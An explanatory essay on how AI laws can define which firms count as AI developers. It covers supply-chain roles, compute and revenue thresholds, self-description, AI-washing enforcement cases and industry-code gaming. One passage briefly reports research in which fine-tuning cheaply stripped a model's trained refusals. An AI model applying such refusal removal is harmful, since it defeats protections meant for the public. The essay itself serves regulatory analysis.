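# How regulators can define which firms count as AI developers

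## What a rule that picks out AI developers has to do

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often place duties on the companies that make it, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious accidents. Every such law has a scope rule that determines which firms or models it covers. By August 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had statutes for the most capable general-purpose models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Other laws also cover much smaller firms. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, small differences in wording can determine whether a law covers a handful of laboratories or almost any business that alters an AI system.

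Legislators cannot simply write "AI developers" and leave it there, because AI products rarely come from one company.

### One product, several firms

A hospital's doctors might use a program that drafts patient notes. Four organisations may have contributed to each draft. The first trained a foundation model, which learns from broad data and which others can adapt to many tasks. Training means showing the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input, until its predictions improve. Most of the cost is computing. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one multiplication is one operation.

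The second firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of clinical text so that it writes the way doctors write. The third builds the application by adding a screen, a link to the hospital's records and some standing instructions, without changing the parameters. The hospital just uses the result. Each time a doctor asks for a draft, somebody's computers run the trained model, a step called inference. Inference doesn't change the parameters, but it also uses computing power, and a model can often answer a question better by making several attempts instead of one.

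The second firm can get access to the model in two ways. The first firm may keep the parameters on its own servers and charge customers to send requests or fine-tune the model. Or it may publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and then it has little control over how people use it. A firm can also get much of a model's ability without its parameters through distillation, which means collecting the answers of a strong "teacher" model and training a smaller "student" to imitate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself produce a model that surpasses the best current ones.

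A rule has to specify which firms in the AI supply chain owe which duties. A developer usually means a firm that trains an AI model or substantially changes one (the EU calls it a "provider"), and a deployer is a firm that uses an AI system made by someone else. These definitions leave out the firms in between. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act divides the chain into providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, each with its own obligations. This division reflects differences in what each group knows. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know of flaws that someone earlier in the chain has already found, and that no single entity controls the whole chain.

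The firm that first trains a model has the money and staff to build in protections before anyone else touches it, which is a reason to put most of the obligations on that firm, but later firms can remove those protections. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning cheaply removed a model's trained refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact, and others in which fine-tuning on harmless-looking data weakened the refusals by accident. Modification can also make a model more capable. The paper cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which most of the techniques studied raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

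The main reason not to cover modifiers as well is that there are so many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Williams and colleagues also define "downstream developer" broadly enough to include firms that only write software around a model, which would make the hospital's application builder a developer. But they would require the original developer to limit what modification can do, and would add direct duties only for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

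In practice, the chain can be less tidy, as the coding company Cursor shows. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for writing software. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its researchers took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, and continued its general training on a large body of code. They then trained it by trial and error on programming tasks that imitate sessions in Cursor's own product. Cursor offered the resulting model to its customers, so it was modifier, application builder and seller at once. The chain also included Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, through which the commercial licence for Kimi was arranged.

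A law that assigned responsibility for a model by share of compute would have to say which total it meant. Cursor built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor executive Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. But The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports his figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, which is a different fraction. The law would also have to account for changes in how a firm builds its models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that by the time of the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor was training new models from scratch.

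Cursor is not unusual in having several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. "Developer" is a role, so a scope rule has to define it with a test that a particular company either meets or fails.

### Five kinds of scope rule

Legislators have five main ways to write that test.

Regulators can rely on self-description, so that the law covers firms that call themselves AI developers in public statements or official filings. This rule is easy to administer, but it lets each firm decide whether it is covered. VentureBeat reported that when Cursor launched Composer 2, it presented itself as a serious AI research lab and did not mention the Chinese base model. A company addressing a different audience might have stressed the base model and called itself a software business.

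A rule based on product category covers firms that make a certain type of product, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It can apply regardless of the firm's size or the model's power.

A law with a compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, and therefore the firms that trained them. Several laws use such a threshold to define a frontier model, a term that otherwise means one of the most capable foundation models of its time.

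An entity-based rule instead uses characteristics of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Such a rule usually has to count affiliates (companies under common ownership or control), because otherwise a firm could escape it by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

Finally, a capability test covers models by how well they perform on set tasks, such as finding security holes in software.

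Legislators can combine these criteria, as California does with a compute threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. A sixth possible criterion is the number of people who use a model. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This criterion works less well for AI models because nobody can count users before release, and the maker of an open-weight model may never learn how many people use it.

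### The target and the proxy

Legislators can rarely measure the thing they want to regulate. A frontier AI law is meant to cover a dangerous capability or activity, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or a company training such a model without precautions. The law's text has to name something a person can look up or count, and this stand-in for the real target is called a proxy.

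The fullest official discussion of the gap comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. They define a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. They favor thresholds because obligations should match the risk and firms should have the resources to meet them. American law often uses such rules. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision as "systemically important". A bank just above that line is not much more dangerous than one just below it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues concede that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point.

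In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) follows the literature on regulation in calling a rule over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulating given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should have included. A rule based on headcount could be both. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look fairly small by that measure, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how much a small developer can do. They also noted that such a rule might cover huge companies from other industries that were only trying out AI.

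A rule can do harm by covering too many firms or too few. Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes for the Center for Data Innovation that over-inclusion works as a "compliance tax", because developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk must still pay for audits and reports. It also applies a regime meant for exceptional cases to ordinary ones. Under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside the regime designed for them. Which error is worse depends on what the law requires. Covering fifty firms too many does little harm if they only have to submit a short annual filing, but it could stop fifty projects if they need a license.

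Gaming is a different problem from either, though it usually leads to under-inclusion. A firm games a scope rule when it changes the feature the rule measures without changing the activity the rule is meant to cover. For example, it might hire contractors to stay below a headcount threshold, or describe its model as a "tool". Redrawing a badly drawn line will fix the misclassification of honest firms, but firms that game the rule will adjust to each new line.

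Schuett separates *what* a law regulates, its material scope, from *who* it regulates, its personal scope. His paper covers only material scope and describes personal scope as a difficult question that needs its own paper. A rule about models still needs a rule about who is responsible for each model, and the Cursor case depends on that second rule.

### Five yardsticks

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Three of the factors the department must consider can be used to judge any rule that defines which firms count as AI developers.

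The statute favours definitions that a firm can apply to itself before it begins to train or deploy a model. Proxies differ greatly in whether they allow this. A developer estimates training compute beforehand because it has to budget for it, and it already knows last year's revenue, but it can't get test results until the model exists. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require a firm to choose its training data carefully if the firm learns only after release that the law covers it.

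A rule should make it simple to determine whether a firm is an AI developer. How simple this is depends partly on the quantity being measured and partly on whether people agree on how to measure it. Schuett calls a similar requirement practicability, meaning that a concrete case should take little effort to decide, using information that people typically have. Revenue meets this requirement fairly well. The two versions of Robinson's "quarter" suggest that compute does worse when one firm builds on another's model.

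Outsiders have to be able to verify which firms the rule covers. The California report points to an earlier AI rule in New York that left each firm alone to decide whether it was covered. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which firms showed no sign of complying and outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or breaking the rule. An independent laboratory can in principle repeat a capability test. Compute is harder to check without access to the data centre, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures.

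Two more criteria should be added to California's three. One is whether the measure is hard to game. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists resistance to circumvention as a merit of compute. This seems right for a firm that trains a large model from scratch, since using less compute normally means accepting a weaker model, whereas a firm can reorganise its staff on paper without weakening its model. Distillation weakens the argument, however, because a student model gets much of its teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. How well compute resists gaming therefore depends on whether the law also counts the compute used to train the teacher.

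The measure must also stay accurate as technology changes, which is the purpose of the yearly review in California's statute. Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to figures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, and a threshold that once caught only the leading firms comes to catch firms well behind them. Meanwhile, the compute needed for any given capability falls. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts at inference. Existing thresholds do not count inference compute. A fixed threshold can therefore catch models that are no longer exceptional and miss small ones that are.

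Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but compute can be measured earlier. Bommasani and colleagues think legislators should first choose the measure that fits the law's purpose, and only then adjust for what is practical. If a law uses training compute at all, they think it may work best as an easy first filter to find firms that deserve a closer look. They also want a way to replace the measure itself, because updating the threshold will not help once the measure has stopped tracking the risk.

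## Letting firms describe themselves

A law that covered every company calling itself an AI developer would be easy to write and cheap to administer. Each firm would know before it trained anything whether the law applied to it, and the regulator would only have to read websites and filings. But companies choose how to describe themselves mainly with investors and customers in mind. Financial economists have measured how much a new name can be worth to a company, because companies announce name changes on known dates and their share prices are public.

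### What a name is worth

Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau published the best-known of these measurements in 2001, in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*. They looked at 95 firms that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999, during the dotcom boom. Studies of this type calculate a share's abnormal return for each day around the announcement, which is its actual return minus the return predicted by a benchmark such as the whole market. Adding up the daily figures gives the cumulative abnormal return. According to Rau, in *Name Changes*, the firms' cumulative abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days surrounding the announcement, and the shares showed no sign of drifting back down afterwards.

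A new name can be real news if the company is moving into a better business. Investors would then be right to pay more, and a regulator could learn something from the name too. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau therefore compared firms by how much they had to do with the internet. The gain on the announcement day was similar for all of them, so investors seem to have been paying for the name itself. Other research from the period found larger gains where a firm backed its new name with further strategic moves, so what firms did may also have mattered. Lamont, in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, points out that almost all of the 95 firms traded over the counter and not on a major exchange. Very small stocks often make strange jumps.

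After the market crashed in mid-2000, the incentive reversed. Few companies were still adding ".com" to their names, and a growing number were removing it. *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (Cooper, Khorana and colleagues, 2005) found that firms that removed it gained about 64% over the sixty days surrounding the announcement. A regulator who had listed internet companies by name in 1999 and again in 2001 would have had two rather different lists, and much of the difference would have reflected changes in naming fashion.

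Lamont, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian, traces the habit of taking fashionable names back to around 1960, when American Music Guild, which sold phonograph records door to door, renamed itself Space-Tone before selling shares to the public. In December 2017, the shares of Long Island Iced Tea Corp. rose almost 300% when it renamed itself Long Blockchain. Even an unchanged name can affect a company's share price. The shares of Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey maker of industrial machinery, swung in January 2026 on news about the territory of Greenland.

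In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European startups classed as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI mattered to the product. Some of those firms had got the label from outside databases, so the mistake was not always theirs. Lamont's newer count covers only labels that companies chose, and it includes 33 AI-themed name changes on major US exchanges from 2023 to April 2026, 17 of them in 2025. Several of the firms had previously named themselves after the last trend. The NFT Gaming Co became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI.

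Most of these changes, as far as Lamont knows, did little for the share price, but two in April 2026 raised it sharply. Myseum, a company with annual revenue of $550, added ".AI" to its name and rose 129%. The shoe company Allbirds said it would become NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. Brown (2026) reports that Allbirds was selling its shoe business for $39 million and planned to raise $50 million to enter AI computing infrastructure, and that its shares passed $24 but were back below $10 within weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that Allbirds had never offered an AI product and had no experience with data centres.

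Lamont sees no reason to doubt that such firms intend to change their business. If NewBird AI does what it announced, it will supply computing power to companies that train models but won't train any itself, so a frontier AI law wouldn't need to cover it. A rule based on company names would cover it anyway, and would miss Google and Meta.

### When the claim is false

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, calls a false claim to use AI "AI washing". The name follows "greenwashing", the exaggeration of a firm's environmental record. In *SEC Fines Two Investment Advisers for "AI Washing"*, Blass, Kelly and colleagues (2024) write that the SEC's greenwashing cases looked like a model for its AI washing cases. The AI washing cases are useful here because investigators checked what each firm had built.

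In March 2024, the SEC announced cases against two investment advisers over their claims about AI (SEC, 2024). Delphia had said from 2019 to 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found both claims false. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, with Delphia paying $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

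Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, is the more instructive case for drafting a scope rule. It sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every Presto Voice unit in commercial use from November 2021 to September 2022 ran on speech recognition that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Presto was a deployer, but it described itself as a developer by calling the system "our technology". It did not begin work on its own system until early 2022.

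In September 2022 Presto started installing units with its own speech recognition, which made it a developer of sorts, but it overstated what the system could do. It told investors that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking, when the software only turned the customer's speech into text and a worker, often in the Philippines or India, entered every order. In January 2023 a Presto executive complained internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began testing a better version in June 2023, but it still needed a person for about 70% of orders. Presto had also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but that figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by workers abroad.

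Presto and the company it merged with raised about $65 million from investors in two offerings while these statements were in circulation. The SEC ordered Presto to stop but imposed no fine. Ropes & Gray (2025) attributed the lack of a fine to Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

The other 2025 case is both criminal and civil, and has not been proved in court. Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose app was supposed to let shoppers buy from any retail website with one tap. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York allege that he told investors the app did this with its own AI and needed people only for unusual "edge cases". They say the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders. They also say he raised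 more than $40 million partly on these claims and told employees to keep the automation rate secret. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison, and the SEC has sued him separately. Saniger pleaded not guilty, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025) reported in December.

Presto licensed another firm's AI and later built a separate system of its own. According to prosecutors, Nate acquired AI from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. A regulator could not have learned from either company's public statements how much of the product was the company's own work, or how much of it was AI at all. The SEC later worked that out for Presto from internal messages and contracts, using powers that few AI regulators have.

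### Claiming the label and disclaiming it

All four firms exaggerated their AI work. A law that attaches duties to the label "AI developer" gives firms a reason to downplay that work, and existing law is much worse at catching them when they do.

A firm gains by calling itself an AI developer if the label is worth more to it, in investment and sales, than the duties cost. The label may be worth a lot to a startup raising money in a boom, but an audit requirement or a licence could outweigh that value, especially for a firm whose customers don't care who trained the model. But a firm rarely has to choose, because it can tell investors one thing and a regulator another. Cursor, for example, could honestly have described Composer 2 as proprietary AI in a pitch and as "software built on third-party models" in a compliance filing.

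Anti-fraud law mostly covers what companies tell investors to raise money. Presto violated Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which makes it unlawful to obtain money or property in the sale of securities through an untrue statement of a material fact, or by leaving out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. The SEC only has to prove negligence, not intent, but it must show that there was a sale of securities and that the false statement brought in money. A company that plays down its AI work to a regulator usually sells no shares by doing so. Quinn Emanuel (2026) describes the SEC as applying "familiar theories" to AI companies rather than writing new law, so these requirements still apply in the SEC's AI cases.

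Listed companies have an extra reason to describe themselves accurately. If one hid the fact that an expensive AI law applied to it, investors could say that it had misled them about its costs. Private companies must also tell investors the truth when they sell shares, but those investors may already know that the company trains models and prefer that the regulator not find out.

Overclaiming also gives investors a financial reason to ask questions and complain. In December 2022, an asset manager who had looked into Presto told the company to be "front and center" about having only one commercial deployment and no patented technology. When a firm quietly decides that a safety law does not apply to it, the people who might suffer are members of the general public, who have no reason to read its filings.

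The biggest problem with letting firms describe themselves is that "AI developer" has no fixed meaning. Presto's claim to have eliminated human order taking was false because humans were taking the orders, but "We are not an AI developer" can be false only if the term is defined. US federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency, but a prosecutor could do little with that law if each firm defined the term for itself. Once a legislature defines the term, it has adopted one of the other scope rules, and the firm's statement only reports whether it meets that rule.

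It is unclear how many firms would disclaim the label if it brought serious duties. Companies dropped "dotcom" from their names once it hurt them, but the pressure came from investors, not the law. The "null compliance" with New York's earlier AI rule is consistent with firms disclaiming the label but doesn't prove that they would. Firms that change their industry codes when money depends on them are a closer parallel.

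### Covered because it signed

A voluntary commitment is also a scope rule, because it covers the firms that sign it. The current American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. webindia123 (2026) calls the accord "morally binding" in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police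 yourselves."

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On 3 December the White House set deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. Reuters lists SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX now owns xAI. Even a list of six companies therefore requires a decision about how to treat affiliates.

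The list covers the companies with the strongest models fairly well, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is also unambiguous, because anyone can check whether a company signed. It was quick too, with the first deadline falling three months after the ceremony, when a statute would probably still have been in committee.

But the six do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both train their own foundation models, or Cursor, which now trains models from scratch. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models Americans can download, are also missing. Nothing about these companies' models explains their absence. The accord treats Amazon differently from Meta only because Meta signed it and Amazon did not, whereas a compute threshold or a capability test would at least require a reason for the distinction.

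Signing may even carry more legal risk than staying out. If a signatory told investors that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the SEC could treat that much as it treated Presto's claims. A developer that never signed has made no such claim. The firms with the most to fear from an audit therefore have the best reason not to sign, and a list of volunteers will tend to leave out some of the firms that a safety law most needs to cover. According to Open Magazine, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. It would then have to decide which other firms to cover, and the list of signatories provides no principle for adding a seventh.

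### What self-description can do

Self-description is still useful, because a firm knows things about itself that a regulator would need months to find out. Presto's executives knew throughout 2022 how much their system depended on people, while outside analysts were still guessing more than a year later. Any scope rule based on compute or spending has to start from figures that the firm supplies. How well self-description works depends on whether the law asks for a label or for facts, and on what happens to a firm that answers falsely.

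Investment advisers show how this can work. Firms fill in their own registration forms, but US law defines an adviser by what it does and requires those above a certain size to register with the SEC. Registration brings duties such as complying with the Marketing Rule, one of the rules that Delphia and Global Predictions broke. It forbids registered advisers to publish advertisements with untrue statements of material fact.

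An AI registration duty could follow the same pattern. Every company that sells an AI product and earns more than a low revenue threshold would file a short form, signed by an executive, whether or not it thought the main law applied to it. This would remove the ambiguity that undermined New York's rule, because a firm that filed nothing would be in breach. The form would ask whether the firm has trained a model or changed one's parameters, whose model it started from, and how much computing power it used. These answers can be checked, and the questions avoid the word "developer". An investment bank asked Presto similar questions in August 2023: whether the supplier provided "the underlying AI technology", and whether Presto owned all of the technology underneath the product under any customer agreement. The answers to those two questions would have classified Presto correctly at any point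 in its history.

Legislators could also check a company's filing against what it tells investors. A law could presume that a company is a developer if it tells investors it trains its own models, and let the company show otherwise. A firm that described itself differently in its filing would then have to explain the difference to a regulator that could fine it. Some companies would respond by toning down their claims to investors, and the SEC would probably not object. The presumption would not help with a firm that avoids disclosing its training work even to investors, which a private company with patient backers can do.

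Including too many firms matters less at this stage than it would for audits or licences. NewBird AI would lose about an afternoon if it had to fill in a form reporting that it has never trained a model. The penalty for a false answer has to be much heavier than that. Delphia's $225,000 penalty might worry a small adviser, but it would be trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so penalties would have to rise with the size of the firm or the cost of the duties it avoided.

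## How industry codes class firms, and how firms move between them

A registration form can collect facts about a firm, but a law still needs a rule for classifying the firm from those facts. Governments have long had such rules for industries. Statistical agencies give workplaces a numerical code based on written definitions, and other laws use those codes. A legislature could cover AI developers by listing the codes that bring a firm under the law. Companies have sometimes stood to gain from having one code instead of another, but they had to change their sales figures to get it, whereas the dotcom firms only had to change their names.

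### Who assigns the codes

The United States uses two systems of industry codes. The Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) dates from the 1930s and gives each industry a four-digit code, whose first two digits mark a broader group. The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which the US shares with Canada and Mexico, uses six-digit codes and began to replace SIC in federal statistics in 1997. The three countries revise NAICS every five years. The US government last revised SIC in 1987, but the SEC still uses it to classify listed companies.

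NAICS classifies establishments, usually single physical locations such as a factory or a shop. The Census Bureau (2024) gives the example of a hotel with a restaurant inside it. If the restaurant is a separate establishment, it gets its own code. If the two form one establishment and the rooms bring in more money than the meals, the whole establishment gets the hotel code.

According to an archived Census Bureau FAQ, no central agency assigns, monitors or approves NAICS codes. Agencies code businesses for their own purposes, so the same business can have different codes. The Census Bureau goes mainly by sales and the Bureau of Labor Statistics by what employees do, so an online retailer with a large warehouse may count as a retailer in the Census Bureau's register and a warehouse in the Bureau of Labor Statistics'. If an establishment owns chip designs but has other firms make the chips,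 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts it as a semiconductor manufacturer and the Census Bureau does not. The Census Bureau tried to identify such businesses with extra questions in several rounds of its economic census, but dropped the questions in 2022 because respondents kept misreading them.

Listed companies choose their own SIC codes. According to *SIC Codes* (2016), a note for securities lawyers, a company picks one when it first registers to sell shares to the public, based mainly on its primary source of revenue. The SEC uses the code to decide which of its staff review the company's filings, and it may challenge a later change. A follow-up note, *SIC Codes* (2023), explains that a company must request a new code by email, and that the code must reflect its primary source of revenue, which gives the SEC a definition to check the company's choice against.

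Firms also choose the wrong code by mistake. In a pilot for the 2022 economic census, the Census Bureau tested a search tool that suggests codes based on a firm's description of its business. Using about 7,000 responses from single-location businesses whose correct code it already knew, the bureau estimated that 75.5% of such firms would get the right one. These were simple businesses with no obvious reason to lie. The bureau says that among the harder cases are companies that publish software but also do consulting or provide computing infrastructure, and many AI companies fit that description.

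### One company, one industry

A company with several lines of business may have several codes, but investors and regulators often want only one, for its primary industry. For listed companies, this is the industry of the segment with the largest share of sales. *Industry Window Dressing* (Chen, Cohen and Lou, 2013) gives the example of a firm with 51% of its sales in technology and 49% in lumber, which counts as a technology firm. If the percentages were reversed, it would count as a lumber firm, even though its business would be almost the same.

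According to the NAICS manual, an establishment's main activity should ideally be the one with the largest share of production costs and capital investment, but agencies may use revenue or employment instead because those figures are easier to get. Costs and revenue will usually point to the same activity for a lumber mill, but they won't for a company that has spent a billion dollars training a model and has barely begun to sell it.

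Statistics Canada warns in *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) that putting a large, complex company into a single sector can misrepresent what it does. It adds that anyone who uses NAICS for legal or administrative purposes is responsible for that use. In its *Notice of NAICS 2022 Final Decisions* (2021), the White House's Office of Management and Budget eliminated its separate directive on classifying whole enterprises by industry.

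### Firms just over the line

Since 1976, American accounting rules have required companies to report separately on any industry segment that brings in more than 10% of sales, so outsiders can see how close a conglomerate is to changing its primary industry. Chen, Cohen and Lou (2016) used these reports to study US conglomerates from 1980 to 2010, with almost 46,000 yearly observations. They grouped the companies by the share of sales from a given industry, in steps of five percentage points, and looked for abrupt changes at 50%, a method called a discontinuity design. Companies with 48% and 52% of their sales in technology should be much alike, so if they differ sharply and companies at 43% and 48% do not, the classification is the likely reason.

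They first compared how investors treated the two groups. A company's industry beta measures how strongly its share price moves with other shares in that industry. It averaged 0.178 for companies with 45–50% of their sales in the industry and 0.286 for those with 50–55%, about 60% higher. Of the mutual funds that specialised in the industry, 23.1% held companies just below the line and 32.8% held companies just above it, a relative difference of about 40%. The share of a company's stock analysts who specialised in the industry was 32.7% just below the line and 52.0% just above it. These figures come from the version of the study dated February 2016, the month the *Review of Financial Studies* accepted it. The 2013 draft by Chen and colleagues has the same 60% and 40% differences, but a slightly smaller gap for analysts.

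If investors judge a company partly by its industry code, managers have a reason to want a code that investors favour. Chen and colleagues called an industry favourable if it ranked among the top 20 of about 70 by how much money mutual funds had moved into its shares in the previous year. Share prices in the industries with the largest inflows tended to rise that year and fall back over the next two. Ranking industries by how expensive their shares were compared with the long-run average gave nearly the same results.

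They then looked at conglomerates whose two largest segments were in one favourable and one unfavourable industry. If managers did not care about the code, the number of companies would change smoothly as the favourable industry's share of sales passed 50%. Instead, the number jumped by 29%, the same figure as in the 2013 draft, so there were about 129 companies just above 50% for every 100 just below it. Economists call this clustering bunching, and also find it at legal thresholds for company size.

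If conglomerates were simply putting more effort into booming industries, companies at 30% would move up along with companies at 48%, and there would be no jump at exactly 50%. Chen and colleagues found no similar jump anywhere else in the distribution. They also found none when they sorted the same companies by each segment's share of profits or assets, neither of which determines the code.

Some companies apparently crossed the line by cutting prices. Among those with 50–55% of their sales in the favourable industry, profit margins in that segment were almost 18% lower than in the groups just below and above that range, while margins in the other segment were normal. Inventories grew about 30% more slowly at companies just over the line, which is consistent with selling off stock. But capital investment and research spending did not jump, so these companies do not seem to have been building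 up their business in the favourable industry. Others may have crossed the line only through their accounting. Companies that switched into a favourable industry were 39% more likely than non-switchers to restate their accounts later, compared with a base rate of 4.5%.

One company in the study, Rock of Ages, mined stone and made gravestones, but its industry code classed it as a retailer. In 2008, when commodity prices were rising sharply and investors were putting large sums into mining funds, it shifted some of its sales to its mining segment. Mining then brought in 50.7% of sales, and the company was reclassified as a mining company.

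Companies and their executives profited from switching. Around the announcement of their annual results, companies that had switched into a favourable industry earned returns 1.4 percentage points higher than others. Their share offerings rose by 41% in the following year, and their executives sold more of their own shares. Over 18 months, the switchers' shares then lost about 9% relative to those of companies that had switched in other ways. Companies that had moved their investment into the favourable industry along with their sales showed no such increase in share offerings or executives' share sales, which suggests that the others were taking advantage of the industry label while the industry was in favour.

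The design cannot prove all of this. The test of whether the code affects investors assumes that chance decides which side of the line a company lands on, but the main finding is that managers choose. Investors might therefore be reacting to some other difference between companies whose managers chose differently. Chen and colleagues checked this by looking at conglomerates whose two main industries were both favourable or both unfavourable, so that managers had little to gain from switching. The beta still jumped, from 0.156 to 0.235. Investors who go by the official code are not necessarily naive, since a fund's own rules may require it. In the published abstract, Chen and colleagues are more guarded than in the abstract of the 2013 draft, and conclude only that managers "appear to exploit" the rule.

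The statistics also cannot show which companies manipulated their sales, because a company with 51% of its sales in a fashionable industry may just have had a good year there.

The main result is about firms getting into a profitable category, whereas firms would mostly want to get out of one that brought legal duties. Chen and colleagues give some evidence of avoidance too, reporting in a footnote that firms also clustered on the side of the line that kept them out of the 20 least favourable industries.

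### Where AI developers would fall

The 2022 edition of NAICS has no industry for training AI models. The work could fall under software publishing, computing infrastructure or scientific research, depending on who fills in the form. Statistics Canada was asked, partly because of AI, to review the category that contains data centres, but it postponed the review until after the 2027 edition. On the usual five-year cycle, the following edition is due in 2032.

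A new code would solve only part of the problem, because a test based on the largest share of sales measures only how important an activity is to the company. Amazon trains its own foundation models, but its SIC code is 5961, for catalogue and mail-order houses. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Either company could train a very dangerous model without changing its primary industry. The test also fails for a laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months but had no product, and so had no largest segment by sales.

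A firm that did fall under the test could escape it more easily than Rock of Ages changed its code. A laboratory with $1 billion in sales from its models could merge with a wholesaler that sells $1.1 billion of office equipment. The merged firm would count as an office equipment company, even if it trained as many models as before.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, uses a broader test of a company's primary industry. It weighs receipts, employees and costs across the company and its affiliates, and may also consider patents, contracts and assets, according to *How does SBA determine a concern's “primary industry”?* in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. This test would correctly classify a laboratory with no sales, because almost all its costs come from research and training. A price cut would also affect the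 result less. But the rule doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets, so a firm with a mixed business would find it harder to predict its classification. The test also still assigns each company only one industry, whereas a law meant to cover Meta has to apply to any company that trains frontier models, however much else it does.

A rule that relies on an industry code is also affected by later changes to that code. The U.S. Small Business Administration sets a size limit for each NAICS industry, below which a firm counts as small. The proposed 2027 revision of the US codes would put makers of custom architectural millwork, whose limit is 500 employees, under the same code as office furniture makers, whose limit is 1,100. According to the U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce's *Take Action*, which opposes the change, the merged industry would take the higher limit, and much larger firms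 could then compete for federal contracts reserved for small ones.

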